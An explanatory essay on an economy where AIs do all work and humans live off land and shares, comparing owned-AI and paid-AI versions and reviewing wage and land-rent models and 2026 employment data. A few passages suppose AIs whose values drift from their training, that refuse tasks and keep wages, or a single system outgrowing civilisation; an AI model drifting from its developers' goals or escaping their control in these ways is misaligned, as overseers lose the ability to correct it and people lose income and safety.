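# An economy in which AIs do all the work and humans live off what they own

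## The scenario: AIs work, humans own

Most households today live mainly off wages. If AI systems and robots did all productive work, people would need some other income. One possibility is that humans would own land and companies, live off the proceeds, and buy what the AIs make. Daniel Filan, a podcaster who interviews AI safety researchers, described such an economy in February 2026 in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. His guest, Guive Assadi, had recently published an essay in favour of letting AIs own property. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories.

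Filan described a scenario set in "the year 2100 or whatever". By then there are several kinds of fairly smart AI, with desires that persist from one transaction to the next. For a few decades, some of them had to work with humans because they were better than humans at some things and worse at others, and during that time they became part of the human system of property. Now AIs do basically all the work, and humans own some land or some corporations. The AIs are very productive and are happy to sell the many valuable things they make. Assadi agreed that this was the right picture.

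If AIs had property rights, they could hardly be property themselves. Assadi said humans would instead own "basically anything except AI": land, the companies that build AIs, the companies that supply data and computing power, and firms that make things other than AIs.

AIs need not be the only sellers. A company with human shareholders could hire AIs, sell what they make and pay the profit to those shareholders. Humans would then be both customers and owners, and some of the other customers would be AIs with their own money.

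The idea is older than today's AI. In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson, on the blog Overcoming Bias, asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. A person of working age would look for a place that valued their skills, sold good things at low prices and kept theft and violence in check. A retiree would care less about the demand for their skills and just as much about prices and safety. Hanson thought humans would be like the worker until robots became vastly more capable than people, and like the retiree after that. At that point humans would have little skill to offer, and would mostly need the robots to be law-abiding enough to respect human property. Their "retirement income" should then buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world.

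The comparison is a good one, but it assumes without argument that humans, like retirees, will arrive with savings. Low prices and honest neighbours do very little for someone who arrives without savings.

### Where an owner's income comes from

Economists call the inputs that production needs *factors of production*. Labour is work. Capital is productive things that someone can make and accumulate, such as factories, chips and robots; Philip Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives the homelier case of the chair and scissors in a barber shop. Land means sites and natural resources, whose quantity investment cannot increase. (Trammell often uses "capital" for everything productive besides labour, land included. The narrower sense is more useful here, because robots can multiply and land cannot.)

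A *factor share* is the fraction of total income that goes to one factor, such as labour. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts the labour share in the United States at 60 percent and models how AI might change it by 2030. In the paper's extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, but the labour share is still 45 percent. Filan's sketch goes much further, to an economy in which humans earn almost nothing by working.

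An input's earnings depend on its *marginal product*, the extra output from one more unit of it. Suppose a workshop with ten robots makes 100 chairs a day, and an eleventh robot would raise that to 108. The workshop will pay up to eight chairs' worth a day to rent the extra robot. If the robot's owner asks for much less, other workshops will bid the price up. So in a competitive market the robot earns about eight chairs' worth a day, and since the robots are interchangeable, each of the other ten earns the same.

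That calculation doesn't depend on whether the owner works or knows how to make chairs. The scenario makes economic sense because buyers pay for how useful a thing is, so a person with no useful skills can still earn an income by owning something useful.

This income may not last. As long as production also needs human labour, each extra unit of capital adds less than the one before. Trammell gives the example of a third hammer, which is not much use to people with two hands. High earnings also attract rivals, who build more robots and push the price down towards what a robot costs. Economists use *rent* to mean income from owning something scarce that competitors cannot reproduce, such as a fine beach. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, since part of what a tenant pays each month is for the building, which a competitor could copy.

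*Dividends* are the part of a company's profit that it pays to its shareholders. If the company holds a site or a patent that nobody else can have, its dividends may include some rent along with an ordinary return on its machines. A *rentier* is someone who lives off property of any kind rather than work, so a shareholder counts as well as a landlord. Assadi calls humans in Filan's economy "pure rentiers".

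### Who gets what the AIs earn

Writers on this scenario disagree about something that changes all the sums, namely whether the AIs are themselves property.

In the owned-AI version of this scenario, AIs and robots are capital, like a lathe, and whatever they earn goes to the people who own them. Trammell and Patel take this view, and they expect the share of income paid to robot-owners to rise towards 100% once human labour is no longer a bottleneck.

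In the paid-AI version, which Assadi defends in *The case for AI property rights*, the AIs earn wages and keep them. He said on the podcast that this made no sense for a model like Claude 4.5 Opus, then current, but would make sense for AIs with fairly consistent goals across different settings. Those AIs could refuse a task, demand wages, sign contracts, and hold stocks, bonds or land as a human can. His precedent for the change is the abolition of slavery, after which former slave owners kept their other property.

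Humans' income can depend heavily on whether AIs are owned or paid. Suppose a hundred people live in an economy that produces goods worth 1,000 a year, and none of them works. Land earns 50 of this, and AIs, robots, factories and companies earn the other 950. In the owned-AI version, the humans receive all 1,000. In the paid-AI version, the AIs might earn 600 in wages, which leaves the humans 400.

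| Source of income | Amount | Recipient, owned-AI version | Recipient, paid-AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 50 | Humans | Humans |
| Factories, companies and other capital | 350 | Humans | Humans |
| Work of AIs | 600 | Humans | AIs |
| **Human total** | | **1,000** | **400** |

Land's 5 percent is the only one of these numbers with any support. It matches Trammell's rough figure for the share of world income that goes to natural resources today, though that figure leaves out the value of city sites. The 600 is made up, and AI wages could be far lower if AIs are cheap to copy. The 600 also covers only the first year, before the AIs have used any savings to buy land or shares.

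The humans get an average of 10 each in the version where the AIs are owned and 4 each in the version where the AIs are paid. If ten of the hundred people own everything, the other ninety get nothing in either version.

Filan asked Assadi why anyone would pay to build an AI that keeps its wages. Assadi recalled Filan's earlier suspicion that such schemes are secretly proposals to pause AI. His first reply was that developers would train AIs to willingly hand over most of what they earn. Filan objected that a developer who can train an AI to give away its income can presumably train it to do anything else the developer wants, in which case AI property rights add little to human safety. Assadi agreed that this would be so if the training were guaranteed to work forever. He expects it to work on early AIs, but he also expects the values of later AIs to drift, and the property rights are meant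 for those later AIs.

His other reply was a compromise in which the developer owns only part of the AI, or the AI pays over a fixed share of its wages. Filan found that easier to accept and mentioned a 10 percent tax as an example. In the invented economy, 10 percent of AI wages is 60, which would raise the human total to 460. If the AIs handed over all their wages, the total would return to 1,000. The two versions are therefore the ends of a range, and many legal arrangements would fall between them.

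### Nearby scenarios

Filan's economy still has prices and budgets, though people sometimes picture full automation making everything free. Output of 1,000 is finite whatever the units are. Trammell imagines quadrillionaires bidding for a particular beach, which no number of robots can duplicate. Similarly, Hanson's retirees get a comfortable place but not a central one, because others can pay more.

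In this scenario, AIs have no jobs to offer humans. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also propose economic rights for AIs, but they suppose that AIs will go on wanting human labour, for instance to maintain data centres. Assadi says his proposal differs from theirs on this point and in its claim that AI rights give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. Without jobs, humans would lose both their wages and the leverage that workers have when they can threaten to stop working.

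State payments could also let people live without working. In a footnote, Trammell describes an economy in which the state owns all the capital, AI entrepreneurs compete to run it, and people receive cash from time to time. People decide what to consume and take part in politics, but have no say in production. In the invented economy, such a state could collect the whole 1,000 and pay each person 10, the same income they would get if they owned everything in equal shares. Their legal position would differ, though, because a shareholder has something to sell, borrow against or defend in court, while someone on a state payment depends on the next budget. Real arrangements would probably mix the two by taxing owners to pay people who own little.

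### What has to be true

The scenario requires full automation, meaning that AIs and robots can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Cost matters because a robot that lays bricks perfectly but costs ten times a bricklayer's wage would not replace the bricklayer.

Trammell uses the same phrase for a slightly weaker condition, in which capital is abundant and it is technologically feasible to automate every good and service, or a close substitute for it. Under that definition, people might still work, and their wages might even be very high. The definition also deals with the objection that some jobs, such as singing or playing football, are human by nature, because the machine-made alternative only has to be good enough that consumers do not rush to spend their growing incomes on the human kind. It takes a further argument to show that wages would be too low for anyone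 to live on.

The paid-AI version also requires many AIs that arrive gradually. If a single system outgrew the rest of civilisation in a few days, Assadi writes, it would have no reason to keep the existing economy going and no other agents to worry about. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve their own software without needing more chips, at 5 to 10 percent. Otherwise he expects humans and AIs to work together for a long time, because AIs are far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others, and he expects the AIs to emerge from that period with a system of property descended from the human one. The owned-AI version instead assumes that AIs far more capable than their owners will keep doing what the owners want. Both versions require markets, and courts or something like them that still recognise a human's title to a field or a share.

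Forecasts of when any of this might happen differ by decades, and they do not all concern the same event. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project in November, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation and gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters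 Update Their AI Timelines*, which surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AI would outperform strong professionals across non-physical work before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that over half of Anthropic's staff, but only 5 percent of US workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030.

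Of these dates, only Erdil's 2040 is for full automation. The others leave out physical work or concern a single occupation, so bricklayers and nurses could still earn wages for some time after the dates Lifland and colleagues give.

The speed of the transition matters to the scenario. Filan's sketch allows a few decades in which AIs work beside humans and get used to human property law. Erdil's median forecast leaves about fourteen years, and the AI Futures Project's forecast leaves hardly any for office work. Lifland and colleagues add that companies are not on track to align the AI researcher they expect in 2027. If they are right, that undercuts the version in which humans own the AIs too. A short transition would also hurt ordinary people even if every AI behaved perfectly, because they would have only a few more years of wages to buy the land and shares they are supposed to live on.

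## Why wages would no longer support people

Machines have been taking over human work for two centuries, and average wages have risen over the same period. Most economists conclude that automation creates at least as many opportunities as it destroys. Barnett (2025) notes this in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, but argues that AI could be different. Anyone who agrees has to explain what would change.

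The usual explanation for rising wages is that machines needed people to run them. One worker can't use a third hammer, but a second worker could, so a workshop with spare hammers will pay well for more workers. So as investors build more capital, each hour of work earns more.

### How easily machines can replace people

The size of this effect depends on how readily firms can replace workers with machines. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which firms raise their capital per worker when wages rise 1 percent relative to the cost of capital. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026) gives an example in which wages rise 10 percent relative to equipment costs and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, which is an elasticity of 2. If they used only 5 percent more, the elasticity would be 0.5.

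Capital and labour are *gross complements* if the elasticity is below 1 and *gross substitutes* if it is above 1. Suppose capital per worker doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, the return on each machine relative to the wage falls to a quarter, so total capital income halves relative to labour income. With an elasticity of 2, the relative return falls by only about 30 percent, so capital income rises to 1.4 times its old level relative to labour income. The table starts from a capital share of 40 percent because the labour share is 60 percent.

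| Elasticity of substitution | Capital share if capital per worker doubles | Capital share if capital per worker rises a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.07% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 49% | 95% |

The wage rises in all of these cases because each worker has more machines to work with. Even in the bottom right corner, where labour's share has fallen to 5 percent, workers are better off than when they started. An argument that shows a *relative decline* (a falling share of total income) therefore isn't enough to show an *absolute decline* (a fall in what people can afford), which needs a separate argument.

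Most evidence from the past puts the elasticity below 1. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found a long-run value between 0.45 and 0.87. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected 3,186 estimates with an average of 0.9, which fell to 0.3 after correcting for weak methods and for publication bias, the tendency of some results to be published more easily than others.

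Trammell cites the review by Knoblach and colleagues against the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow indefinitely as the rich accumulate capital. That would require an elasticity above 1. Trammell adds that among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares, and that inventors mostly look for ways to save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input. Growth in the richest countries has also been roughly steady for centuries, whereas each technical advance would have permanently raised the growth rate if machines could already multiply without more workers.

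These estimates all come from machines that needed human operators, so they are a poor guide to robots that can build, run and repair other robots, and they don't show that AI won't lower wages. If anything, they make the change look bigger, because full automation would end the shortage of workers that has kept wages rising. That is why Trammell expects the robot owners' share of income to approach 100 percent.

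Albrecht agrees that labour's share of income would fall, but argues that it would reach zero only if machines could replace people perfectly in everything, or if capital grew without limit relative to labour. Unlimited growth requires that one more machine always earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward savers for waiting. AI hardware goes out of date fast. If it loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want another 3 percent, the return has to stay above 33 percent forever. If the return falls below that, for example because land runs short, capital stops accumulating, perhaps with its share of income at 70 or 80 percent.

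People could live very well on a smaller labour share of a much larger income, but only if something important still needed human workers. If output had grown tenfold, a labour share of 20 percent would come to more than three times what all workers earn now. Full automation assumes that nothing important needs human workers, so they could not keep such a share.

### Barnett's model: more workers on the same land

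Barnett argues for an absolute decline. The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as technology that can replace human workers in every task, physical ones included. Because such a system does what a worker does, Barnett counts it as extra labour and not as capital. Output is then

Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c

where Y is output, L is labour (people plus AIs), K is other capital such as factories and railways, W is land and A is the level of technology. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1, so doubling all the inputs doubles output. Barnett defends this by imagining a second, identical Earth, which would produce as much as the first. In practice people can double the workers and the factories but not the land.

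In a competitive market the wage equals the marginal product of labour, which is a · A · L^(a−1) · K^b · W^c. With illustrative values of a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, a thousandfold increase in both labour and capital on the same land raises output about 500 times but multiplies the wage by 1,000^(−0.1), or about 0.5. Technology would have to double to keep the wage from falling. If labour alone grows a thousandfold, the wage is multiplied by 1,000^(−0.4) and falls to about 6 percent of what it was.

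Labour still receives 60 percent of income in this model, but AIs do nearly all of the work. If there were a thousand AI workers for every human, human wages would come to 0.06 percent of total income.

Barnett thinks something like the 6 percent case could happen fairly soon, because AIs may multiply faster than the things they work with. The world's supply of computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge job, slowed by permitting. But AIs could also help build railways and do research. In the example, technology only has to double to make up for a thousandfold increase in labour and capital, which would take 35 years at 2 percent a year. For this reason, Barnett agrees that wages might rise for many years after AGI.

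The long-run argument for falling wages depends on technology having limits. If productivity grew just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Improvement must therefore slow down at some point, and after that each further thousandfold increase in labour and capital would halve the wage again. This argument is convincing about the very distant future, but it has little bearing on the next hundred years, when technology might still improve a great deal.

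Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to survive, at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years. These are personal guesses from January 2025, not results of the equation, and they already allow for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer to hire humans. The equation is rough because it fixes the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at exactly 1, a value that both reviews of the evidence reject. If land is harder to replace than the equation assumes, wages would fall faster.

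Before AGI, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers would die, labour would become scarcer and wages would recover. An AI that costs less to run than a person costs to feed removes that floor, because it can keep working at a wage on which humans starve. The same land could grow wheat or hold computers, and a large enough population of AIs could bid up the price of land until a day's work no longer bought a day's food. Barnett's forecast covers only wages, and people might still live comfortably on investments, state payments or charity.

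### What comparative advantage proves

A common reply is that people will always have a *comparative advantage* in something, even if AIs are better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can bake 100 loaves or sew 100 shirts, and a person can bake 1 loaf or sew 2 shirts. Each shirt the AI sews means one less loaf baked, but each shirt the person sews means only half a loaf less. If shirts sell for three quarters of a loaf, the person should sew, because they earn one and a half loaves an hour instead of the one they could bake. The AI's owner also gains, because they get each shirt for three quarters of a loaf instead of giving up a whole loaf to have the AI sew it.

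The argument proves that trade can leave both sides better off, but not that the person can live on the proceeds. Nobody will pay more than one loaf for a shirt the AI could sew at that price, so the person can earn at most 2 loaves an hour, or 16 in an eight-hour day. If food and a room cost the equivalent of 20 loaves a day, the person can't pay for both, even with a job. Barnett likewise argues that comparative advantage is compatible with wages at any level, including wages too low to buy enough calories.

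Even the gain from trade depends on dealings with people taking little of the AI's time. In the example, a person's hour of sewing saves the AI 72 seconds. If explaining the work and checking the stitching takes longer than that, the AI loses time by hiring the person. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economists tend to assume people will stay useful enough for comparative advantage to protect them, and have trouble imagining workers whose output is worth no more than it costs to employ them.

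A better reply is that people fed themselves before AIs existed and could do so again. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, turns this into a formal result.

### Restrepo's model: wages tied to the cost of computing

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work if they have enough computing power, and in which computing power keeps growing. Some work is a *bottleneck*, meaning that the economy can't keep growing unless there is more of it or its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. In the long run AI does all the bottleneck work, possibly with people working alongside it. If all work is of this kind, output settles at

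Y = A · (Q + H)

where Q is all the computing power in the economy, H is the computing power it would take to replace every human worker, and A is now the output from one unit of computing.

A worker in this economy earns the value of the computing that their work saves. In the shirt example, an hour of human sewing frees a fiftieth of an hour of AI time, so it pays a fiftieth of the value of an hour of AI time. The wage stays above zero as long as computing is scarce enough to have other uses. But it stops rising with the economy, because more chips increase Q without changing H.

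Labour's share of income is H divided by Q + H, where H is the computing power of human brains and Q is that of computers, so it approaches zero as Q grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second, that all the world's computers together currently perform 10^21, and that the eventual limit might be 10^54. Eight billion brains would perform between 8 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^27. Near the limit, labour's share would be less than one part in 10^26.

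By the same numbers, this outcome is some way off. Today's computing capacity would have to double 13 to 23 times to match that of the world's brains, and labour would still receive half of all income at that point. If an AI needed less computing than a brain to do the same job, that point would come sooner, perhaps much sooner.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would end up at least as high as they were before AGI, even though labour's share of income would collapse. If a group of workers set up a zone without AI, they could produce as much there as they did before. In a competitive market, moving them there could not raise total output, so their earnings in the AI economy must be worth at least as much as what they could produce in the zone.

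This seems to contradict Barnett, but the two models differ mainly over land. If c is zero in Barnett's equation, labour and capital can grow a thousandfold together without changing the wage. If c is positive, people in the AI-free zone have to outbid data centre operators for the fields they need. Restrepo concedes that the proof fails when other resources are scarce, but expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy too, and shows that the sum of wages and land rents would still rise. That result is much less reassuring for people who have to rent land than for those who own it.

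The proof also covers only total wages. When an important line of work is limited only by a skill that AI lacks, a person with that skill can earn a large premium until AI learns it. Wages adjust gradually if computing power limits automation, but they can drop suddenly if the limit is knowing how to automate a task.

In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are much less sure that workers gain. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no computing, but workers would be moving from today's partial automation, and it is unclear whether that step would help them. They also doubt that labour and computing are the only scarce inputs, and mention rare earth minerals as another. These doubts matter more than Restrepo's proof to a person deciding whether to rely on wages, because farms, mines and houses all use things that computing can't create.

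### Work that people want a human to do

The main exception is work that customers value because a human does it. If people spend part of their income on such work, that part goes to human workers however good the machines are. Suppose people spend a fifth of the economy's yearly output of 1,000 on human performers, waiters and carers. Wages are then 200 and grow whenever the economy grows.

Labour's share could even rise. A household might spend 60 on machine-made goods and 40 on human services. If machine-made goods become ten times cheaper and the household buys three times as many, it spends 18 on them and has 82 left for human services. Economists call this the *Baumol effect*. Trammell agrees that it would happen if AI remained unable to do some important kinds of work, and that demand for labour would then "go off the charts". But for labour's share to rise this way, people must tire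 of machine-made goods fairly quickly and must not accept a machine's version of the service.

Restrepo thinks that enough computing could make up for a missing human touch in nearly everything. People who insist on a human therapist today might change their minds if an AI matched the best therapists in the world, knew them perfectly and was always available. Parents might not keep a sick child away from a better doctor because it wasn't human. Restrepo still expects people to do some kinds of work that the economy doesn't need more of in order to grow, such as crafts, hospitality and live performance. But their pay can't exceed the cost of the computing that would replace them, so it doesn't keep up with the economy.

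Thompson and colleagues argue that Restrepo's cap on wages doesn't apply to sport. They are right, because spectators care about human struggle and achievement, and it is hard to see what quantity of computing could replace an athlete. They also note that people spend more on health care, entertainment and education as they get richer. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who pay for health care mostly want to get well, and so far only humans have been able to treat them.

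So the exception is real, but nobody knows how large it is. Professional athletes could do very well while most people, who lack the talent for such work, earned little. Demand for human workers would also depend on who had the money. Human shareholders might want human waiters, but AIs spending their own wages would have no obvious reason to prefer them. Even well-paid people who served the owners of land and robots would still depend on those owners.

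### Employment in 2026

Employment figures for 2026 don't yet show this. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied monthly records from ADP, an American payroll company, for a fixed set of firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people. Employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI. They found no sign of widespread job losses.

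Young workers have done worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace, compared with a gap of 15 percent a year earlier. The gap comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from layoffs, and there is no comparable gap among older workers. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to help with their own work. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if AI were already replacing some workers and complementing others.

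It is not clear how much of this AI has caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that the pattern is stronger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the study, agreed that young workers were struggling but thought it was a mistake to blame AI. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in June, July and August 2026, relative to older graduates or young people without degrees.

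Even if AI explains the whole gap, this is a long way from full automation. In 2026 people still do most physical work, and experienced workers in jobs exposed to AI have kept those jobs. Pay matters as well as employment, because in Barnett's and Restrepo's models people can keep working while their wages fall to what a machine would cost. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had so far adjusted employment rather than base pay.

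## Income from land

People who can't live on wages need to own something. Nobody can build more land, so landowners are protected from new competition. That makes land look like the safest choice, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay landowners much.

### Ricardo's theory of rent

In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), David Ricardo explained rent by comparing good land with bad. Suppose the same labour and equipment yields 100 quarters of grain on a good plot, 90 on a middling one and 80 on a poor one (a quarter is eight bushels). As long as there is good land to spare, nobody pays rent for it. Once the population grows and farmers have to start on the middling land, a farmer keeps 90 quarters whether he uses a middling plot for free or pays 10 in rent for a good one. When farmers need the poor land too, the rent of a good plot rises to 20 and that of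 a middling plot to 10, while a poor plot earns no rent.

Rent can also rise when farmers spend more on the same land. If £1,000 spent on a plot yields 100 quarters of grain and a second £1,000 adds only 85, the landlord can charge 15 quarters in rent. By spending the second £1,000, the tenant has shown that 85 quarters is an acceptable return, and other farmers would pay the difference to take over the plot.

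Rent therefore depends on how much better a plot is than the worst plot in use, and better technology can lower it. Suppose a new fertiliser adds 40 quarters to the yield of each plot. The good and middling plots now produce 140 and 130 quarters, as much together as all three plots produced before. If people want no more grain than they did, farmers abandon the poor plot, the middling one stops earning rent, and the rent of the good one falls from 20 quarters to 10. Grain also becomes cheaper, so each quarter of rent is worth less. Ricardo expected rents to recover only after cheap food had led to a larger population.

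AI could lower rents by finding ways to get more out of each acre, but it could also raise them by adding machines that need space and energy.

### When automation raises rent

Land is also somewhere to live, and some places are much nicer than others. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models what happens to the price of something in fixed supply, such as a good location, when machines make other goods cheap. People in the model start with a fixed total of general-purpose resources. They can consume these directly or turn them into automated goods, and they can also trade land with each other. Total rent is then

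R = (β/γ) · (M − qX)

where M is the total of resources, q is what one automated good costs and X is how many of them people buy, so qX is total spending on automated goods. β and γ measure how much people value land and the resources they consume directly. Their tastes are such that they always spend β/γ times as much on land as on those resources.

In this model, automation raises rent only if it reduces total spending on automated goods, which leaves people more money to bid for land. Lower prices alone aren't enough, since people may buy so much more that they spend more in total.

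Suppose people have resources of 100, spend 40 on automated goods, and spend a quarter of the remaining 60 on land, so rent is 15. If the price of automated goods halves and people buy one and a half times as many, they spend 30 on them and have 70 left, so rent rises to 17.5. If they instead buy three times as many, they spend 60 and have 40 left, so rent falls to 10.

Whether the price of land rises or falls depends on how quickly people tire of automated goods. A household soon has enough chairs, but it might go on wanting more medical research or entertainment for a long time. Song simulated both cases in an economy where machines became 100,000 times more productive and the price of land could never exceed 10. The price rose from about 2.8 to 9.9 when people tired of the goods quickly, and fell from about 3.8 to almost nothing when they tired slowly.

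This is a good reply to the claim that cheap goods must make land expensive, but the model makes two simplifications that matter a great deal under full automation. It holds total resources fixed. If they grew, people could spend more on both automated goods and land. It also treats land only as something people enjoy, so no factory or data centre bids for a site.

The result is very different under Barnett's equation, in which land is an input to production and landowners receive a constant fraction of output. In the example where a thousandfold increase halved the wage, the rent of every plot would therefore rise about 500-fold.

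### How much of the world's income goes to land

Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, calculate that owners of minerals, fossil fuels, timber, cropland and pasture receive less than 5 percent of world income. Their share was about 3 percent in 2019 and has shown no trend for half a century, although the world's population doubled and both capital and labour grew much faster than the use of farmland, fresh water or timber.

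If other inputs were poor substitutes for natural resources, the share of income going to natural resources should have risen as they became relatively scarce. Eden and Kuruc conclude that this share is unlikely to grow much, at least while the human population stays near its past sizes. Full automation could take the economy far outside that range. The table applies their formula to larger changes, starting from a share of 3 percent. The elasticity here measures how easily capital and labour together can replace natural resources.

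| Elasticity of substitution | Share if capital and labour double relative to resources | Tenfold | Thousandfold | Millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 24% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 0.8 | 3.5% | 5% | 15% | 49% |
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

An elasticity of 0.5 is hard to reconcile with the last fifty years, because the share would have risen noticeably. An elasticity of 0.8 can't be distinguished from 1 over that period, because it would have raised the share only from 3 to 3.5 percent, and ordinary swings in the price of oil would hide that rise. The difference between 0.8 and 1 becomes large only once machines have multiplied a thousandfold or more. A flat share in the past is therefore decent evidence about the early decades of an automated economy but poor evidence about its later stages.

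Trammell thinks land's share of income may stay low for a long time, but will presumably reach 100 percent if technology approaches its limits and solar panels and robot factories fill the world. By then, investors would have built robots until another one barely covered its cost, and the remaining income would go to the owners of things that nobody can build, such as land.

Land rents may take a long time to rise, partly because robot factories don't need workers nearby. Trammell points out that the factories could go to the emptiest parts of the world, and perhaps eventually to international waters or space. By Ricardo's reasoning, owners of better sites can't charge much extra, because plenty of unused land would serve a robot factory nearly as well.

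A small share of a huge economy could still be a good income. If wages now make up 60 percent of income and natural resources 5 percent, output would have to grow twelvefold for resource owners to receive as much as all workers do today. But that income wouldn't go to the same people as wages do. Trammell notes, following Piketty, that foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources, so even a country rich in minerals may not receive the rent on them. The share of income that goes to natural resources also limits how much a government could raise from a land tax.

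Counting city land would make the share much higher, but that land is valuable mainly because it is close to other people. Firms with no employees would have less reason to pay for that closeness, although people might still pay a lot to live near their friends.

### Why a house is different from land

Trammell argues that a cheap house, which many people would count as owning land, is about the worst asset to hold during a leap in automation. Such a house plays no part in making computers, robots or energy, and very rich people won't compete to buy it. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans.

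The price of a median American house, $411,000 in Trammell's example, would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana at $920 an acre. Most of a house's price therefore pays for the building, which wears out and which robots could replace cheaply, or for its closeness to other people. More recently, FRED's *Median Sales Price of Existing Homes* (2026) puts the median at $429,100 in August, and USDA's *Land Values 2026 Summary* (2026) values Montana farms, including cropland and buildings, at an average of $1,260 an acre. At those prices, the house is worth about 340 acres.

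The pasture wouldn't support a family either. An acre of it rented for $8.30 in 2025, according to Montana State University's *Montana Statewide Per-Acre Lease Rates*. The 447 acres in Trammell's comparison would bring in about $3,700 a year, less than 1 percent of what they cost. Someone who swaps a home for pasture gets a very small income and the hope that someone will one day want the land for solar panels or robot factories.

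That hope may be reasonable, but if Trammell is right that the resource share will stay low for a long time, a family could run out of money before its land becomes valuable. A house at least saves its owner from paying rent, and that benefit grows as land becomes more expensive.

### Who gains and loses when land gets dearer

A rise in land prices helps people who own more land than they use and hurts people who use more than they own. A family that grows its food on its own plot needs no extra money, provided that taxes on the plot don't rise too, because the plot still grows the same amount of food. The family can also choose to sell the plot at the higher price.

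A tenant has no such choice. In the example where rents rise 500-fold and the wage halves, a worker who used to spend a tenth of their wage on renting a plot would need a hundred times their new wage to keep it. The example is extreme because it assumes that technology stands still, but it shows that the same change could make a small landowner rich and leave a neighbour who rents unable to afford a place to live.

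People who buy their food are in a similar position to tenants, because expensive land can make food expensive. Ricardo thought that expensive grain causes high rents and never the other way round, which is true if farmers are the only people who want land. Grain would then cost just as much if every landlord gave up their rent, because its price would still have to cover the cost of growing it on the poorest plot. But suppose an acre of wheat earns 300 a year after costs, and a company will pay 3,000 to put solar panels on it for its AIs. Farmers who rent must match the offer or leave. If enough leave, wheat becomes scarce and its price rises until an acre of wheat also earns 3,000.

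How far food prices rise depends on whether AIs need the same land as farmers. Solar panels work well in deserts where wheat won't grow, and better farming would let people feed themselves from fewer acres. Emmy Powell of the Texas Farm Bureau reports that development and energy projects are already adding pressure to farmland markets in some parts of the United States, and that the national average value of farm real estate has risen nearly 44 percent since 2020. But a national average with several possible causes is weak evidence about the effect of AI.

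Energy is harder to keep separate, because electricity from a desert can either heat a house or run a computer. AIs bidding for it raise the price for everyone on the same grid, so a family that owns its plot but buys fuel, fertiliser or power is only partly protected. Beren, a blogger who has written about whether owning capital would keep humans in control, thinks long-run human survival depends partly on whether AIs find it easier to expand into new resources than to price people out of energy. Beren expects large-scale building in space to take centuries, so until then people and AIs would mostly draw on the same planet's resources.

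Whether AIs are owned or paid makes little difference to a person without land, who is outbid either by other people's machines or by AIs spending their own money. It matters more to landowners as a group. If AIs are paid, landowners could receive a large income from AI tenants, but they could also sell the land to those tenants, and the rent would then stop going to humans.

### What happened to the landed aristocracy

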